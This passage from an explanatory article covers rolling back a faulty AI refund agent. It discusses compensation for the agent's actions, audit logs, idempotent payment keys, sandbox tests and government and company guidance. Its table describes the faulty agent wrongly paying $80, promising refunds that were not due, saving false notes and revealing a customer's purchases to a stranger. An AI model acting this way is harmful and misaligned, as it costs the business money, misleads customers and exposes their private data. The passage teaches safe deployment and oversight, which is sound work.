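Restoring the old agent does not undo the effects of actions the new agent has already taken. The shop has to deal with each effect separately, which engineers call compensation.

| Action by the faulty version | Can the shop undo it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Placed a refund in the queue | Yes, until the money leaves | Cancel it |
| Issued a voucher | Yes, until the customer spends it | Cancel it and explain why |
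| Saved a false note | Yes | Delete it, or restore an earlier copy of the memory |
| Paid $80 for the kettle | Only with the customer's help | Ask for the money back or accept the loss |
| Promised a refund that was not due | No | Send a correction or honour the promise |
| Revealed purchases to a stranger | No | Tell the customer affected and meet any duty to report |

Compensation can also do harm. Charging the kettle's owner $80 without asking might reverse the shop's loss, but she may already have spent the money or reasonably believed it was hers. An employee or an ordinary program with fixed rules should handle such cases, because the faulty agent could select the wrong order again.

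To find the affected customers, the shop needs to know which version handled each run and what that run changed. Lonkar suggests recording the exact identity of both versions, the start and end of the canary, the number of runs, any alerts, the reason for the rollback and every compensating action. With this record, the shop can list all refunds the faulty version issued and check them against the order dates.

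A rollback also makes duplicate payments more likely, because the old version may take over a case where the new one paid but did not record the payment. Gupta and colleagues require every call that performs an action to be idempotent, meaning that an agent can safely repeat it, because models may retry after an error or an unclear result.

For the refund agent, the harness could create a fixed key from the order number and the item, such as "refund-1072-item-1". The payment service would pay once for each key and return the original receipt if it received the key again. The key must not come from the model, which might word it differently the second time, or from the run, which changes when another version takes over. The key should include the item because a customer may be owed separate refunds for two items in one order.

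The shop can test all this in a sandbox before the canary begins. It would stop the new version just after a payment, restore the old version, reopen the case and confirm that the customer receives the money only once. It should also measure how long the switch takes. If a rollback takes two hours and the agent handles 100 runs a day, the faulty version will serve about eight more customers unless the shop first stops it from taking new cases.

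### Government advice and company practice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, expand an agent's scope only after continued evaluation, and reduce its autonomy and access after failures. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. The plan for the refund agent follows these principles, but the agencies leave each organisation to set the share of traffic, the number of runs and the stop conditions.

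The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out the refund agent, which handles personal data and pays out money. But the same document explains how to control high-impact actions, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes critical records. A shop could reasonably conclude from both that it should keep the refund agent in the approval stage until it has strong evidence about the agent's payments.

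Nubank has gone further than the literal advice. Its agents work with balances and addresses, and one arranges repayment plans for customers with overdue loans. Gupta and colleagues say the agents make no unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit or debt, and that customers can contest the results. These safeguards reduce the risk, but of Nubank's agents, the debt agent remains furthest behind human experts in customer satisfaction.

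AI laboratories have had to tighten an earlier stage, the sandbox, since the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The shop could apply OpenAI's new default for severe alerts to its canary release, so that a suspicious refund stops the new version until someone shows that the refund was correct.
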